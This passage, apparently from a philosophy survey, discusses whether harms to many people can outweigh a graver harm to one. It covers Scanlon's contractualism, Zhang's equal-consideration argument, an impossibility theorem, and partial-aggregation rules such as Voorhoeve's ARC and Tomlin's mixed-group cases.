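Michael Otsuka objected that this argument depends on combining claims. B's claim alone only ties with A's, and so does C's. B's and C's claims outweigh A's only when we consider them together, which the restriction to single people's objections seems to forbid. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes more broadly that many of the principles contractualists propose seem to be aggregation under another name.

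A critic can also grant Scanlon's premise and deny that it leads to saving the larger group. A weighted lottery would give David a one in six chance of rescue and the five strangers a five in six chance. Each person's presence would make a difference by raising the chance of rescue for everyone on their side. Zhang adds that, under the tie-breaking argument, C has the same complaint whether she is one of two or one of a billion, although the case for saving a billion seems much stronger.

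The argument also does not cover unequal harms. One person facing paraplegia does not tie with one person facing death, so several cases of paraplegia would have to combine to create a tie before anyone could break it. If they can combine, it is unclear why headaches cannot. Scanlon suggests that only harms serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one may combine, which moves him towards partial aggregation. He later wrote that he found the discussion of aggregation the least satisfactory part of his book. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he still finds the idea of justifying our actions to others appealing, but says that developing a specific moral theory from it may have been a mistake.

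### Zhang's argument from equal consideration

Zhang thinks Scanlon was right to look for a complaint that each member of the larger group could make for herself, but that he chose the wrong one. Zhang first separates the reasons for adopting a rule from the considerations we use when we follow it. Contractualists may not defend a rule by pointing to totals, but each person could have her own reasons for wanting a rule under which the number of people affected matters.

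Her reason is that she wants equal consideration. Suppose that a rescue service would spend twice as much to save A's life as to save B's. B could complain that the service values her life less, and the evidence would be what it is willing to give up for each of them. Zhang applies this to the choice between A on one side and B and C on the other. An agent who saves A gives up two lives for A's sake. To save B, together with C, the agent would have to give up only one. B's life is as important as A's, so if there is reason enough to save A at the cost of two lives, there is stronger reason to save B at the cost of one. When the agent saves A anyway, B can complain on her own behalf, and so can C. In general terms:

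*If X's interest and Y's interest are equally weighty, and V₁ is more valuable than V₂, then a reason of a given strength to give up V₁ for X implies a stronger reason to give up V₂ for Y.*

The complaint grows with the size of the group. An agent who lets a million people die for A's sake, but will not let one person die for B's sake, undervalues B more severely than an agent who lets only two die for A's sake. The argument also doesn't lead to a lottery. Zhang says we should take the option with stronger reasons behind it, just as we should save one person's life rather than draw lots between that life and someone else's arm.

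When harms are unequal, Zhang requires that what we give up for each person be proportional to what that person has at stake. An agent who saves one life and lets a million people become paraplegic gives up an enormous amount for that person. If the agent will not give up even one life to save any of the million from paraplegia, each of them can complain that the difference in what the agent gives up is far out of proportion to the difference in what is at stake.

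Zhang thinks people with headaches cannot make this complaint, because a headache gives the agent no reason at all in a life-or-death choice. In one of Zhang's examples, a stamp collector needs $900 for a rare stamp and will inherit money when his uncle dies. The stamp would be a reason to take out a loan, but it is no reason to hide the uncle's asthma medicine, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. Similarly, someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table misunderstands what kind of value the painting has, not just how much. Zhang says that anyone who lets a person die to prevent headaches makes the same sort of mistake about human life.

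The argument from equal consideration assumes that two deaths are a greater loss than one. Taurek denies this, so the argument gives him no reason to change his mind. Zhang accepts that harms add up to worse outcomes and denies only that a worse total can by itself make an act wrong. The chain from a death to a headache reaches a conclusion about outcomes, so it does not count against Zhang's position.

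Critics such as Fried may still suspect that this is aggregation in disguise, since B makes the complaint in her own name but it succeeds only because C is there too. Zhang's best reply uses a question from Elizabeth Anscombe, who asked whom we wrong if we save the smaller group. If the only reason to save the larger group is that more people survive, no member of it can say that the agent has wronged her in particular. Zhang's account differs from aggregation because it gives each member that complaint, even where the two reach the same verdict. However, this does not vindicate strict pairwise comparison, because Zhang ends up with a form of partial aggregation.

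### When the harms are almost equal

Strict pairwise comparison gives its worst results when the many would suffer almost as much as the one. Suppose we can save either one person from losing both legs and a finger, or a million others from each losing both legs. The one has a slightly stronger claim than any one of the million, so under strict pairwise comparison we must help her and let the million lose their legs.

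Scanlon's tie-breaker makes this harder to accept. If the one patient were not also going to lose a finger, all the claims would be equal, and two people would be enough to outweigh her claim. Because she would, no number is enough, not even a million. Pummer objects to this hypersensitivity in views about which harms are worse, and it is no easier to justify in a view about whom to help.

Parfit and Johann Frick have suggested that contractualists could appeal to considerations outside their theory. On this view, helping the one might not wrong any of the million, but it would still be wrong, all things considered, because much more suffering would result. Zhang rejects this as conceding too much, since a theory of how we should treat each other ought to explain the duty to help other people. The suggestion also makes the verdict on the transmitter room harder to defend. If a large enough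 total can override the strongest individual claim, a contractualist must explain why the enjoyment of a hundred million viewers cannot override Jones's claim.

### A formal dilemma

Could some rule avoid both extremes, protecting people like Jones from huge audiences but not letting one person's small gain defeat everyone else? Fleurbaey and Tungodden, in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), proved that this is harder than it looks. Under the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. Under the tyranny of non-aggregation, a tiny gain to the worst-off person can justify a large sacrifice by any number of well-off people. No rule for ranking outcomes avoids both if it also meets some standard conditions. In plain words, the full set is:

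- *Non-aggregation:* a large gain to one badly off person outweighs a small enough loss to each of the best-off people, however many of them there are.
- *Minimal aggregation:* large enough gains to everyone else outweigh a small enough loss to one person.
- *Weak Pareto:* if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, it is the better outcome.
- *Replication invariance:* if we copy the populations of two outcomes the same number of times, their ranking stays the same.
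- *Pigou–Dalton transfer:* moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, does not make things worse.
- *Transitivity:* the same principle as in the chain from a death to a headache, here applied to "at least as good as".

An invented example shows why these conflict. One person has a well-being of 10 and nine others have 100. Suppose that, under some rule, the outcome is better if the one loses 1 and the others each gain 10, and that a gain of 5 for a badly off person outweighs a loss of 1 for each well-off person, no matter how many well-off people there are.

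If we copy the population 110 times, 110 people have 10 and 990 have 100. By replication invariance, it is still an improvement if the badly off fall to 9 and the well-off rise to 110. Next, we give one badly off person 5 and take 1 from each of the well-off, which is also an improvement. We then share the 5 equally among the badly off, which does not make things worse. After eleven rounds of these two steps, the badly off have gained 55 in total, or 0.5 each, and the well-off have lost 11 each, so the badly off end with 9.5 and the well-off with 99. No step made things worse, so by transitivity the last outcome is at least as good as the first. But everyone has less than at the start, so by weak Pareto it is worse. The same contradiction arises with other figures if we make enough copies.

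Every rule must therefore give up at least one condition. Utilitarians and prioritarians give up non-aggregation. Leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off person and then to the next worst-off, gives up minimal aggregation. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne later examined possible escapes in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. They derived a similar conflict without Pigou–Dalton transfer, and replaced transitivity with the weaker requirement that "better than" never run in a circle.

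Fleurbaey and colleagues also describe a rule that avoids the problem by giving up replication invariance. It weights the best-off person's benefits by 1, the next person's by 2, then 4, 8 and so on, so the worst-off person has more weight than everyone else combined. With two people, this rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15. With two copies of each person, it ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. It is hard to see why doubling the population should reverse the ranking when the proportions are the same, and they prefer to keep replication invariance.

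Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, shows that the conflict remains even without replication invariance or Pigou–Dalton transfer if large gains to some fixed number of people, such as a thousand, must always outweigh a small loss to one. It disappears if the gains must instead go to a fixed share of the population, such as a tenth. But a thousand people are a tenth of a town of 10,000 and a tiny fraction of a country, so a rule of this kind could protect them in the town but not in the country.

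Contractualists can avoid these results in another way, because the results all concern rankings of outcomes by the benefits people receive. Scanlon offers no such ranking, and his verdicts need not be transitive. The example is still awkward for him. Suppose that ten units for a well-off person make a stronger claim than one unit for a badly off person. Pairwise comparison would then approve every step, and a government that took the steps one after another would leave everyone worse off. A contractualist can answer that people should judge the whole series together, and that everyone would reject it. How to treat repeated choices is a separate problem for the theory, and Parfit used it against Scanlon. Most people seem to want what the proof excludes. In *The tyranny puzzle in social preferences* (2015), a questionnaire study, a majority of participants rejected both tyrannies.

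### What it takes to respect separate people

Full aggregators can also appeal to the separateness of persons. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that valuing people separately means having a separate desire for each person's well-being. Someone who wants fudge or chocolate, and does not care which, stops wanting the chocolate once she has the fudge, whereas someone who wants each for its own sake would rather have both. Separate desires add up in this way, so an agent who cares about each of five strangers will want more of them to survive.

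Chappell compares two characters. Aggregating Amy wants each person to flourish. Generic Jim wants only that the worst-off position be as good as possible, so he loses interest in one person's suffering as soon as he finds someone worse off. Amy is plainly the better person, and Chappell concludes that her way of caring shows more respect for separate people. She feels a different loss depending on who dies, rather than seeing people as interchangeable, and she cares about the total only because she cares about the people. Chappell thinks even Scanlon's tie-breaker falls short of this standard if it makes saving a second person any less important because a first is there too.

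This is a strong argument against Jim, but few anti-aggregationists are like him. An agent can want everyone to flourish, as Amy does, and still deny that the total settles what she owes to Jones. Zhang takes this position. Taurek is a closer target, but he too can pass the fudge test, since he agrees that saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone. The test does not show that Aaron and Alex together outweigh Betty. Muñoz suggests that Taurek could represent the value of an outcome as a list with one entry for each person, and rank one outcome above another only if it is higher in some entry and lower in none. Someone who valued outcomes this way would have a separate concern for each person without forming a total. This would not satisfy Chappell, who thinks that any decent person is more troubled the more people die, but both sides would then accept separate concerns and disagree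 about how they combine.

Steuwer has a different idea of what separateness requires. He traces it to a 1958 essay in which Rawls complained that utilitarians treat people as separate places to put benefits and burdens, regardless of how they are related or what they may demand of one another. On this account, people are separate centres of experience who can also make claims on each other, and understand and answer the claims that others make. Amy could have the same generous concern for creatures who were unable to ask her for a reason, but Jones can ask why he must go on suffering. If Amy replies that she wants him to be well and also wants a hundred million other people to enjoy the match, she has described her desires accurately but hasn't given him a reason that any one of those viewers could decently put to him.

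The relational account explains better than Chappell's why the total does not justify the choice to Jones, but it supports strict pairwise comparison less than its defenders might hope. Each of the million people who will lose their legs can also ask for a reason, and "she would have lost a finger as well" is a poor one. Steuwer looks for a way to respect each person's claim that still lets numbers count when the claims are close.

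## Counting small harms only when they are close enough in size

Nagel did much to develop pairwise comparison, but he believed that numbers sometimes matter. Kelleher (2014) recounts in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation* that Nagel thought some claims might be urgent enough to take priority over any number of weaker ones. But he did not think this held when people in severe hardship compete with a much larger group whose hardship is only somewhat less severe. Partial aggregators try to turn this thought into a rule, so they have to say how close in strength weaker claims must be to the competing claims before they can be added up, and why the line falls there.

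### From Kamm and Scanlon to a rule

Kamm set out an early version of this view in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* (2015), Voorhoeve divides her view into two parts. If each member of a group would suffer only a very small loss, we must save one person's life instead, however large the group. If each would suffer a loss close enough to death, we may save the group once it is large enough. Kamm supports the first part with the principle that anyone who is otherwise well has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save another person's life. So long as each person has that duty, no number of sore throats can outweigh the life.

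In 1998, Scanlon suggested that only "relevant" harms may combine. He thought that missing half an hour of television might not be relevant to a stranger's extreme pain, but that blindness or total paralysis might be relevant to death. Kelleher points out that Scanlon never explains what makes a claim relevant. Scanlon suggests only that ignoring a relevant claim would fail to give the person "proper consideration".

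In 2007 Kamm outlined a more ambitious idea, that comparing people one at a time can itself help to explain when numbers should count. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits Voorhoeve with working this idea out in full, in his 2014 article. He calls the resulting principle Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC. In Voorhoeve's statement, it has five clauses. The first three define claims, competition between claims and the strength of a claim in the usual way. The other two are the rule itself:

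4. A claim is relevant when it is "sufficiently strong" by comparison with the strongest claim against it, and only then.
5. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve does not put a number on "sufficiently strong". The simplest way to make the fourth clause exact is to choose a fixed fraction *f*. If *S* is the strength of the strongest competing claim, then a claim of strength *s* counts only if

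*s* ≥ *f* × *S*.

The agent adds up the claims that count on each side and chooses the larger sum.

Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from paraplegia 40, and a claim to be spared a headache 0.01, and that *f* is one quarter. A claim then needs a strength of at least 25 to count against a death. Paraplegia claims meet this threshold, so three of them (120) outweigh a death, though two (80) do not. Headache claims do not meet it, so even a billion of them count for nothing against a death. If we summed all the claims instead, 10,001 headaches (100.01) would outweigh the death.

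The same headache counts when less is at stake. If the strongest competing claim is a sore throat with a strength of 0.02, the cut-off is 0.005, and three headaches outweigh the sore throat. ARC therefore differs from a view on which headaches never matter much. Relevance also does not carry over from one step to the next. In a list of harms from death to a headache, each at least a quarter as strong as the one before, every harm would be relevant to its neighbour, but the last would be irrelevant to the first.

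### What a person may refuse to give up

Voorhoeve justifies ARC as a compromise between two ways of treating people as equals. The aggregative approach gives everyone's well-being the same value, so satisfying two equally strong claims is twice as important as satisfying one. The non-aggregative approach is pairwise comparison. Following Nagel, Voorhoeve thinks each approach is only part of morality. Under ARC, the agent therefore satisfies the greatest sum of claims without departing too far from the result of pairwise comparison.

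To decide when two harms are too far apart in size, Voorhoeve asks what each person could permissibly do if the choice were hers, as Steuwer does in discussing the headache case. Suppose someone can treat either her own oncoming paraplegia or a stranger's fatal illness, both have natural causes, and nobody else can help. It would be admirable to save the stranger, but Voorhoeve thinks she may save her own legs. On this test, a claim is relevant if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim, so paraplegia is relevant to death and a headache is not.

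Voorhoeve uses the person's permission to favour herself as a test of whether the people affected would agree, rather than as extra weight on her side. The permission can therefore matter to a health manager, even though the manager has nothing personally at stake and should not favour anyone. In the headache case everyone affected would agree, and the manager respects their unanimous verdict. There is no such agreement in the paraplegia case, so the manager decides by the greater total.

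In his later work, Voorhoeve explains the test in terms of sympathy, a notion he takes from Adam Smith. The manager imagines being in each person's position, with as much self-concern as morality allows and at least as much concern for strangers as it requires. She can sympathise with someone who wants to press a claim if she would want to press it too in that position. Because her sympathy doesn't depend on what people happen to feel, a man who is desperate to be rid of his headache and does not care who dies gets no more sympathy than anyone else with a headache.

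Voorhoeve uses this account to answer the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who doubted that ARC could explain the public anger at Oregon's ranking of tooth-capping above appendicitis. Hausman thought the anger came from compassion for the patients who would die, while ARC rests on respect for the strongest claim. Voorhoeve replies that ARC rests on both compassion and respect. In his view, we imagine each person's position because we respect her as a separate person, and doing so makes us feel how much more the dying patient has to lose.

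### The charge of circularity

In *The Numbers Always Count* (2016), John Halstead argues that this justification is ad hoc. One could modify the aggregative and non-aggregative approaches in infinitely many ways to make them consistent, and Voorhoeve has picked a modification that gives the popular answers about paraplegia and headaches. Those answers were supposed to follow from the theory, so they should not be the reason for adopting it.

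Voorhoeve answers that moral theories normally get some of their support from judgements about cases. In the method called reflective equilibrium, we look for principles that explain our confident judgements and fit with other principles and ideals we accept. Finding such a principle makes us more confident in both the principle and the judgements. He also denies that his modification is arbitrary, because the non-aggregative approach already distinguishes between claims people may and may not press.

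Halstead's other objection is harder to answer. We fail to sympathise with a person who has a headache only if we set her claim alone against the dying person's. A full aggregator will ask why we should do that when a billion other people have headaches too. So the test seems to assume the non-aggregative approach it was meant to support. Voorhoeve accepts that it does, but says Halstead has misunderstood its purpose. He intends the test for people who already see merit in pairwise comparison, to show them which departures from it are most serious.

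This reply removes the circularity, but it also limits what the test can prove. The test gives people no reason to start giving weight to pairwise comparison. For those who already do, it supports the verdicts about headaches and paraplegia, because it draws on a judgement about a different question. Most of us had views about how much a person must give up to save a stranger before we thought about ranking treatments. Those views could have conflicted with our verdicts, but they do not.

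The test also counts against Kamm's claim that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia cannot outweigh one death. Elsewhere she suggests that many lost arms might together outweigh a life, because nobody has a duty to give up an arm to save a stranger. Voorhoeve points out that she cannot defend the paraplegia claim by appealing to each person's standpoint, since on her own view a person may save herself from paraplegia and let a stranger die. He finds it absurd to think that Britain's National Health Service ought to save the one life and leave 10,000 people paraplegic.

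### Other grounds for relevance

Some partial aggregators may say that relevance has no deeper explanation. Victor Tadros's account comes close to this. On his account, a threat to someone's finger normally gives us a duty to help, but it loses its power to do so when a life is also at stake. Treating relevance as basic is not obviously a mistake, since every moral theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and full aggregators do not usually explain why equal harms should add up at a constant rate. But someone who treats it as basic can say little to people who do not share the intuition, and cannot use the theory to settle a dispute about whether paraplegia or a lost finger is relevant.

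Kelleher is not certain that anything except firm intuitions can support the idea of relevance, but he sketches an explanation. Because of difficulties with small risks of death, he treats relevance as a relation between benefits rather than between people's claims. In his view, preventing a billion headaches may do a great deal of good, but that good is made up of the wrong sort of parts to compete with saving a life. He draws on Roger Crisp and Kai Draper, who hold that a compassionate person cares about people and not about well-being as such. Kelleher suggests that someone who would let a person die to prevent headaches shows more concern for benefits than for the people who receive them.

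Kelleher's charge of caring more about benefits than people describes an attitude that many people find wrong in the headache case, but it does not show which harms are close enough in size to count. A manager who prevents a thousand cases of paraplegia also lets someone die for the sake of a larger total, and Kelleher does not make the same charge against her. Chappell's Aggregating Amy, who wants each person to flourish for that person's own sake, could let a billion headaches outweigh a death without valuing well-being apart from people. Kelleher concedes that his view would still need to appeal to intuitions.

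More recent work separates two kinds of reason. A requiring reason can make an act obligatory, whereas a permitting reason can only make it permissible not to do what would otherwise be obligatory. If saving a stranger's life would mean losing my arm, for example, that loss may permit me to let the stranger die without requiring me to. In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Pummer uses this distinction to combine the view that numbers matter with a limit on aggregation. On his account, requiring reasons add up only partially, and some permitting reasons are individualist, meaning that they depend on individuals taken one at a time. *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025), a critical commentary on the book, welcomes the idea but argues that the two kinds of reason are harder to fit together than Pummer suggests, and that he has not yet done enough to make individualist permitting reasons plausible.

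Voorhoeve's test shows that a person facing paraplegia has a permitting reason, but not that anyone is required to help her. ARC needs the aggregative approach to supply that requirement. Kamm's formulation is more cautious because it only permits us to save the larger group, whereas under ARC we should save it.

### Where the line falls

Any partial aggregator has to count some harms against a grave one and exclude others that are almost as large. Suppose a death is a claim of 100, and smaller claims count against it only if they are at least a quarter as large. Then five people with claims of 25 outweigh a death, but no number of people with claims of 24.9 do. Pummer found this hypersensitivity in breaks in the chain of harms from a death to a headache.

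Part of the difficulty is that the line is vague. It is unclear exactly how large a loss someone may refuse to bear for a stranger, so Voorhoeve's test is unclear in the same places. In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (2024), Liao and Lim reply that many real distinctions have vague boundaries. A light that changes slowly from orange to red is orange at the start and red at the end, even though there is no obvious moment of change. Many people also think that it is wrong to kill one person to save two but permissible to kill one to save some very large number, and cannot say how large the number must be.

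This is a good answer to the objection that a vague line is no line at all, but it does not explain why so much should depend on the line. Little depends on whether we describe a light as orange or red, whereas a small difference in severity would determine whether any number of injuries of a given kind could outweigh a death.

A partial aggregator could soften the break by reducing the weight of claims gradually. Suppose that, against a death, claims of 25 or more count in full, claims of 10 or less count for nothing, and a claim of strength *s* between them counts at (*s* − 10)/15 of its strength. It still takes five people with claims of 24.9 to outweigh a death, the same as for claims of 25. It takes 137 people with claims of 11, and 1,486 with claims of 10.1. As claims approach 10, the number needed grows without limit, so in a population of any given size there is no sudden jump. But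 this rule is more complicated and has less support. Voorhoeve's test gives only a yes or a no, because a person either may put her own claim first or may not, so it provides no basis for counting a claim at a fifteenth of its strength.

Barbara Fried has complained that partial aggregators specify neither their weights nor their cut-off well enough for policy. With the invented figures, raising the fraction from one quarter to one half would make paraplegia irrelevant to death. An official who should have saved three people from paraplegia rather than one from death should then save the one, however many others would become paraplegic. Lowering paraplegia's strength from 40 to 24 while keeping the fraction at one quarter would have the same effect. Full aggregators need weights too, but errors change their verdicts less. If harms are simply summed, the same reduction raises the number of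 paraplegia cases needed to outweigh one death from three to five.

ARC can still help an official. Headaches and harmless skin blemishes are irrelevant to death on any plausible figures, and many partial aggregators are confident that paraplegia is relevant. Defenders of the view disagree about the harms in between. Voorhoeve supposes, for the sake of argument, that losing a finger is not relevant to a death, while Liao and Lim place fingers in the same category as lives. A committee could adopt a line by some fair procedure, as committees do with other vague standards, but it could not claim to have derived the line from ARC.

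Hausman has a more basic worry about policy. Public health systems spend money on minor ailments that could have gone to people with fatal ones, and ARC seems to imply that this widely accepted practice is wrong. Voorhoeve replies that the two kinds of treatment often do not compete. Some minor ailments occasionally have grave complications, which ground relevant claims of their own. And if a public system can treat common ailments more cheaply than private care can, citizens may be willing to contribute more to a system that covers them, which would fund the treatment. Oregon was different, because the poor people whom Medicaid served were not its main funders and covering their dental care was unlikely to enlarge the budget. Voorhoeve's reply is a fair defence of some spending on minor ailments, but where the budget is fixed, ARC still implies that officials should not treat headaches while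 anyone is dying for lack of the money.

### A fixed threshold

On ARC, whether a claim counts depends on what it competes with, so an agent's choice can depend on an option she will not take. Suppose a claim to avoid losing a finger has a strength of 15. Against paraplegia the cut-off is 10, so these claims count, and saving a billion fingers outweighs preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia. But if the agent could also save one person from death, the cut-off rises to 25 and the finger claims no longer count. She should then prevent the paraplegia, even though she still does not save the dying person. Voorhoeve defends this result. Mixed groups of claims raise similar problems.

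Liao and Lim avoid the problem by using one fixed threshold. Claims above it are relevant to all other claims, and claims below it are never relevant to claims above it. They illustrate this with Liao's theory of fundamental conditions, which are what people need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as close relationships, learning, and creative work and play. Food and the ability to think and move about are fundamental conditions, so claims to be saved from death, paralysis or the loss of a finger are above the threshold. Claims about liver spots, grazes and hangovers are below it. A headache caused by a brain tumour is above it, but one caused by eating ice cream too fast is below it.

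The table applies three rules to the invented strengths, using a fixed threshold of 10 in place of Liao and Lim's. It gives the smallest number of people with the lesser harm who would outweigh one person with the greater harm.

| Greater harm and lesser harm | Simple summing | Relative cut-off of one quarter | Fixed threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (100) and paraplegia (40) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
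| Death (100) and a lost finger (15) | 7 | No number | 7 |
| Paraplegia (40) and a lost finger (15) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Death (100) and a headache (0.01) | 10,001 | No number | No number |
| Sore throat (0.02) and a headache (0.01) | 3 | 3 | Either choice is permissible |

The last row shows the version Liao and Lim prefer, which allows us to satisfy claims below the threshold but never requires it. If we can spare either five people or ten from liver spots, we may choose either group. They accept that some readers will find this hard to believe, but they see a problem with requiring us to help the ten. Suppose we can save A's life and prevent five cases of liver spots, or save B's life and prevent ten. If the extra liver spots decide the matter, A loses any chance of rescue because of something trivial. If they do not, adding one life to each side has changed our verdict, although the two lives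 should cancel out.

A fixed threshold gives the agent more consistent choices, but it handles harms near the threshold worse. If one person has a claim of 10 and a million people have claims of 9.9, the relative rule counts every claim and we help the million, whereas under a fixed threshold that only the claim of 10 meets, we help the one. Liao and Lim suppose that a one-inch cut is just above the threshold and a 0.9-inch cut is just below it. We should then treat one person's one-inch cut rather than any number of people with 0.9-inch cuts. They reply that the two injuries are less similar than they look. If the longer cut is above the threshold, it must affect something basic that the shorter one does not, perhaps by damaging a muscle the person needs to move about or by risking a dangerous infection.

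That may be true of some pairs of cuts, but it is much less plausible for abilities that decline smoothly. Liao and Lim say that being able to move at all differs in kind from being able to dunk a basketball, and that the threshold is somewhere between them. But the two ends of a scale can differ in kind even if no two neighbouring points do. Liao and Lim also allow that the threshold may be fuzzy, so that claims about cuts between half an inch and an inch and a half are neither clearly above it nor clearly below it. An agent who has to choose between people with cuts in that range would then get no verdict.

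The fixed threshold also has an awkward consequence for grave harms. All claims above it are relevant to each other, so if a one-inch cut is just above the threshold, enough such cuts outweigh a death. Liao and Lim accept this because they think such a cut would affect basic health. But many people turn to partial aggregation because they don't want large numbers of modest injuries to outweigh a life, and with a fixed threshold they can prevent this only by raising it. If they raise it far enough to exclude lost fingers, one person's lost hand could outweigh a billion lost fingers. The relative cut-off avoids both results, which is a considerable advantage to weigh against its less consistent choices.

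### An egalitarian approach

At a University of Manchester workshop in September 2025, Voorhoeve and Sakamoto presented what they called a new, egalitarian approach to limited aggregation. Sakamoto's paper on the two tyrannies, which came out of joint research with Voorhoeve's university, the London School of Economics, suggests how such an approach could work. The paper's approach ranks whole distributions of well-being instead of sorting claims into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it limits aggregation by giving special protection to people who are badly off.

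The non-aggregation condition in Fleurbaey and Tungodden's proof uses two levels of well-being, a poverty line and a higher line above which people are comfortable. It protects the worst-off person only if she is below the poverty line, and only against losses to people above the higher line. Sakamoto finds this too narrow, because somebody below the poverty line should have the same protection even if another person is slightly worse off. But protection without any lines goes too far. He proves that if a large gain to a worse-off person must always outweigh small enough losses to any number of better-off people, then replication invariance and two other standard conditions leave leximin as the only possible rule. Leximin would save one person from death rather than save any number of people from becoming paraplegic.

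Sakamoto therefore gives up replication invariance and requires that large gains to a big enough share of the population outweigh a small loss to one person. He also rejects the rule that gives each person twice the weight of the next better-off person, because it protects minorities too much at everyone else's expense. The rankings he is looking for have the advantage of being transitive, so an official who used one could not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as she can with ARC.

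The egalitarian approach protects people according to how badly off they are rather than how much they stand to lose, so its verdicts can differ from ARC's. Suppose the poverty line is 20, and a pianist's well-being will fall from 95 to 65 if she loses the use of a hand. ARC protects her against any number of headaches because her loss would be so large. Protection for people below the poverty line doesn't help her, because she will be comfortable either way. An egalitarian may accept this result and think that only the badly off need protection from large numbers of small harms. But it would not satisfy people who object to letting headaches outweigh her injury because of how much she stands to lose, however well off she is.

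## Whether relevance views stay consistent when groups are mixed

In the standard cases, everyone in a group faces the same harm, but real choices are rarely like that. One hospital ward may hold a patient who is dying, several who could lose the use of a limb and many with sprains, and a manager who sends her staff there helps them all. She may have more than two wards to choose from, and new patients may arrive while she is deciding. On a relevance view, mixing harms within a group can change the verdict in surprising ways. Tomlin was prepared to accept the relevance view until he worked through such cases.

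### What a claim must be relevant to

Suppose again that a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100 and that the cut-off for relevance is one quarter. A claim to be saved from a severe impairment has a strength of 34, and a claim to be saved from a mild one has 10. Severe claims are then relevant to death claims, and mild claims are relevant to severe ones, but mild claims are not relevant to death claims.

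Under Voorhoeve's rule, ARC, a claim counts only if it is relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. We can save only one of two groups. Group A contains one person facing death, whose claim has a strength of 100, and group B contains three people facing severe impairments, whose claims have a strength of 34 each. B wins by 102 to 100. Then one person facing a mild impairment, with a claim of 10, joins A, and a billion such people join B. The mild claim in A counts because no claim in B is stronger than 34, but the billion mild claims in B don't count because they are set against a death. A now wins by 110 to 102, although the additions should have strengthened the case for B.

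These figures are adapted from an example by Tomlin, who objects that the rule weights equal claims differently and can even count a weaker claim while ignoring a stronger one. If the billion people in B had claims of 20 instead of 10, those claims still would not count, but the claim of 10 in A would.

Voorhoeve and Kamm defend some other odd results of the relevance view by appealing to respect for the person with the most at stake. Tomlin thinks this defence fails here. We were already going to let the dying person die to help three people with severe impairments, and partial aggregators don't consider that disrespectful. It is hard to see why helping a billion other people as well would make it disrespectful.

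In *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, Mann (2022) nevertheless accepts this reading of ARC, which Tomlin calls anchoring by competition. In her view, a claim loses its weight if satisfying it would mean leaving a much stronger one unmet. This gives us a reason to treat the mild claims differently, since saving B for the sake of its mild claims would leave someone to die, while saving A for the sake of its mild claim would not. But the verdict is still very hard to accept, because one person's mild impairment tips the choice against three people with worse impairments and a billion with the same one.

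We could instead compare every claim with the strongest claim in either group, which Tomlin calls anchoring by strength. All the mild claims then drop out of the example, and B wins by 102 to 100. Tomlin objects to this rule with a case in which a lifeboat crew is heading for eleven people facing mild impairments (110) rather than three facing severe ones (102). The crew then learn that a dying person is with the eleven and could be saved too. Because a death is now at stake, the mild claims no longer count and the severe claims win by 102 to 100, so under this rule, the crew should turn around. The dying person's presence has made her group less worth saving, although the other group has not changed.

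Tomlin also considers two more complicated rules, and under both a group can lose because someone joins it. Under the first, if a mild claim fails to count in either group, no mild claim counts in either. Suppose A has three severe claims and one mild one (112), and B has twelve mild ones (120), so B wins. If a dying person joins B, the mild claim in A no longer counts, so the mild claims in B don't count either, and A wins by 102 to 100. Under the second rule, if a mild claim counts in one group, every claim at least as strong counts in both. One dying person in A then defeats twelve people with mild impairments in B. But if someone with a mild impairment joins A, her claim counts against the mild claims in B, so theirs now count too, and B wins by 120 to 110.

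Tomlin suspects that no rule of this sort can avoid both problems. If claims in different groups face different standards, equal claims can have unequal weight. If all claims face the same standard, adding a strong claim to a group can disqualify weaker claims in that group.

### Matching claims in sequence

Under all of these rules relevance is global, meaning that a claim either counts in the choice as a whole or does not count at all. Victor Tadros proposed making relevance local instead. On his approach, we ask of each pair of opposing claims whether one is strong enough to count against the other. A mild claim may then be powerless against a death but still count against a severe impairment in the same choice. Tomlin sketched a similar idea at the end of his paper and later developed it with Aart van Gils. In outline, their method has three steps:

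1. Find the strongest claim in either group.
2. Look in the other group for enough relevant claims to match it. If there are too few, save the group with the strongest claim.
3. Otherwise, set the matched claims aside and repeat the process with the strongest claim left, until only one group has any claims remaining.

In the first example, the three severe claims in B offset the death in A, with a strength of 2 left over. That remainder belongs to a severe claim, so the mild claim in A is relevant to it and outweighs it. The billion mild claims in B then outweigh the one in A, so B wins. In the lifeboat case, the death again offsets all but 2 of the severe claims' combined strength. The eleven mild claims outweigh that remainder, so the crew stay on course.

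But local relevance allows trivial claims to determine who lives. In a case of Kamm's, we can use a drug either to save A's life or to save B's life and cure C's sore throat. On local relevance, A's and B's claims match each other and nothing matches C's, so we must save B. Kamm thinks a sore throat should not deprive A of her chance of rescue. Steuwer points out that the same thing can happen at the end of a long sequence, in which severe claims match a death, moderate claims match the severe ones, and so on, until a single sore throat determines which of two large groups we must help.

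Van Gils and Tomlin are willing to accept this result, and it seems easier to accept than turning the lifeboat around. Someone will die whichever life we save, and saving B also spares C some discomfort. Still, a coin toss would have given A an even chance of survival, and she loses that chance so that C can be spared a sore throat.

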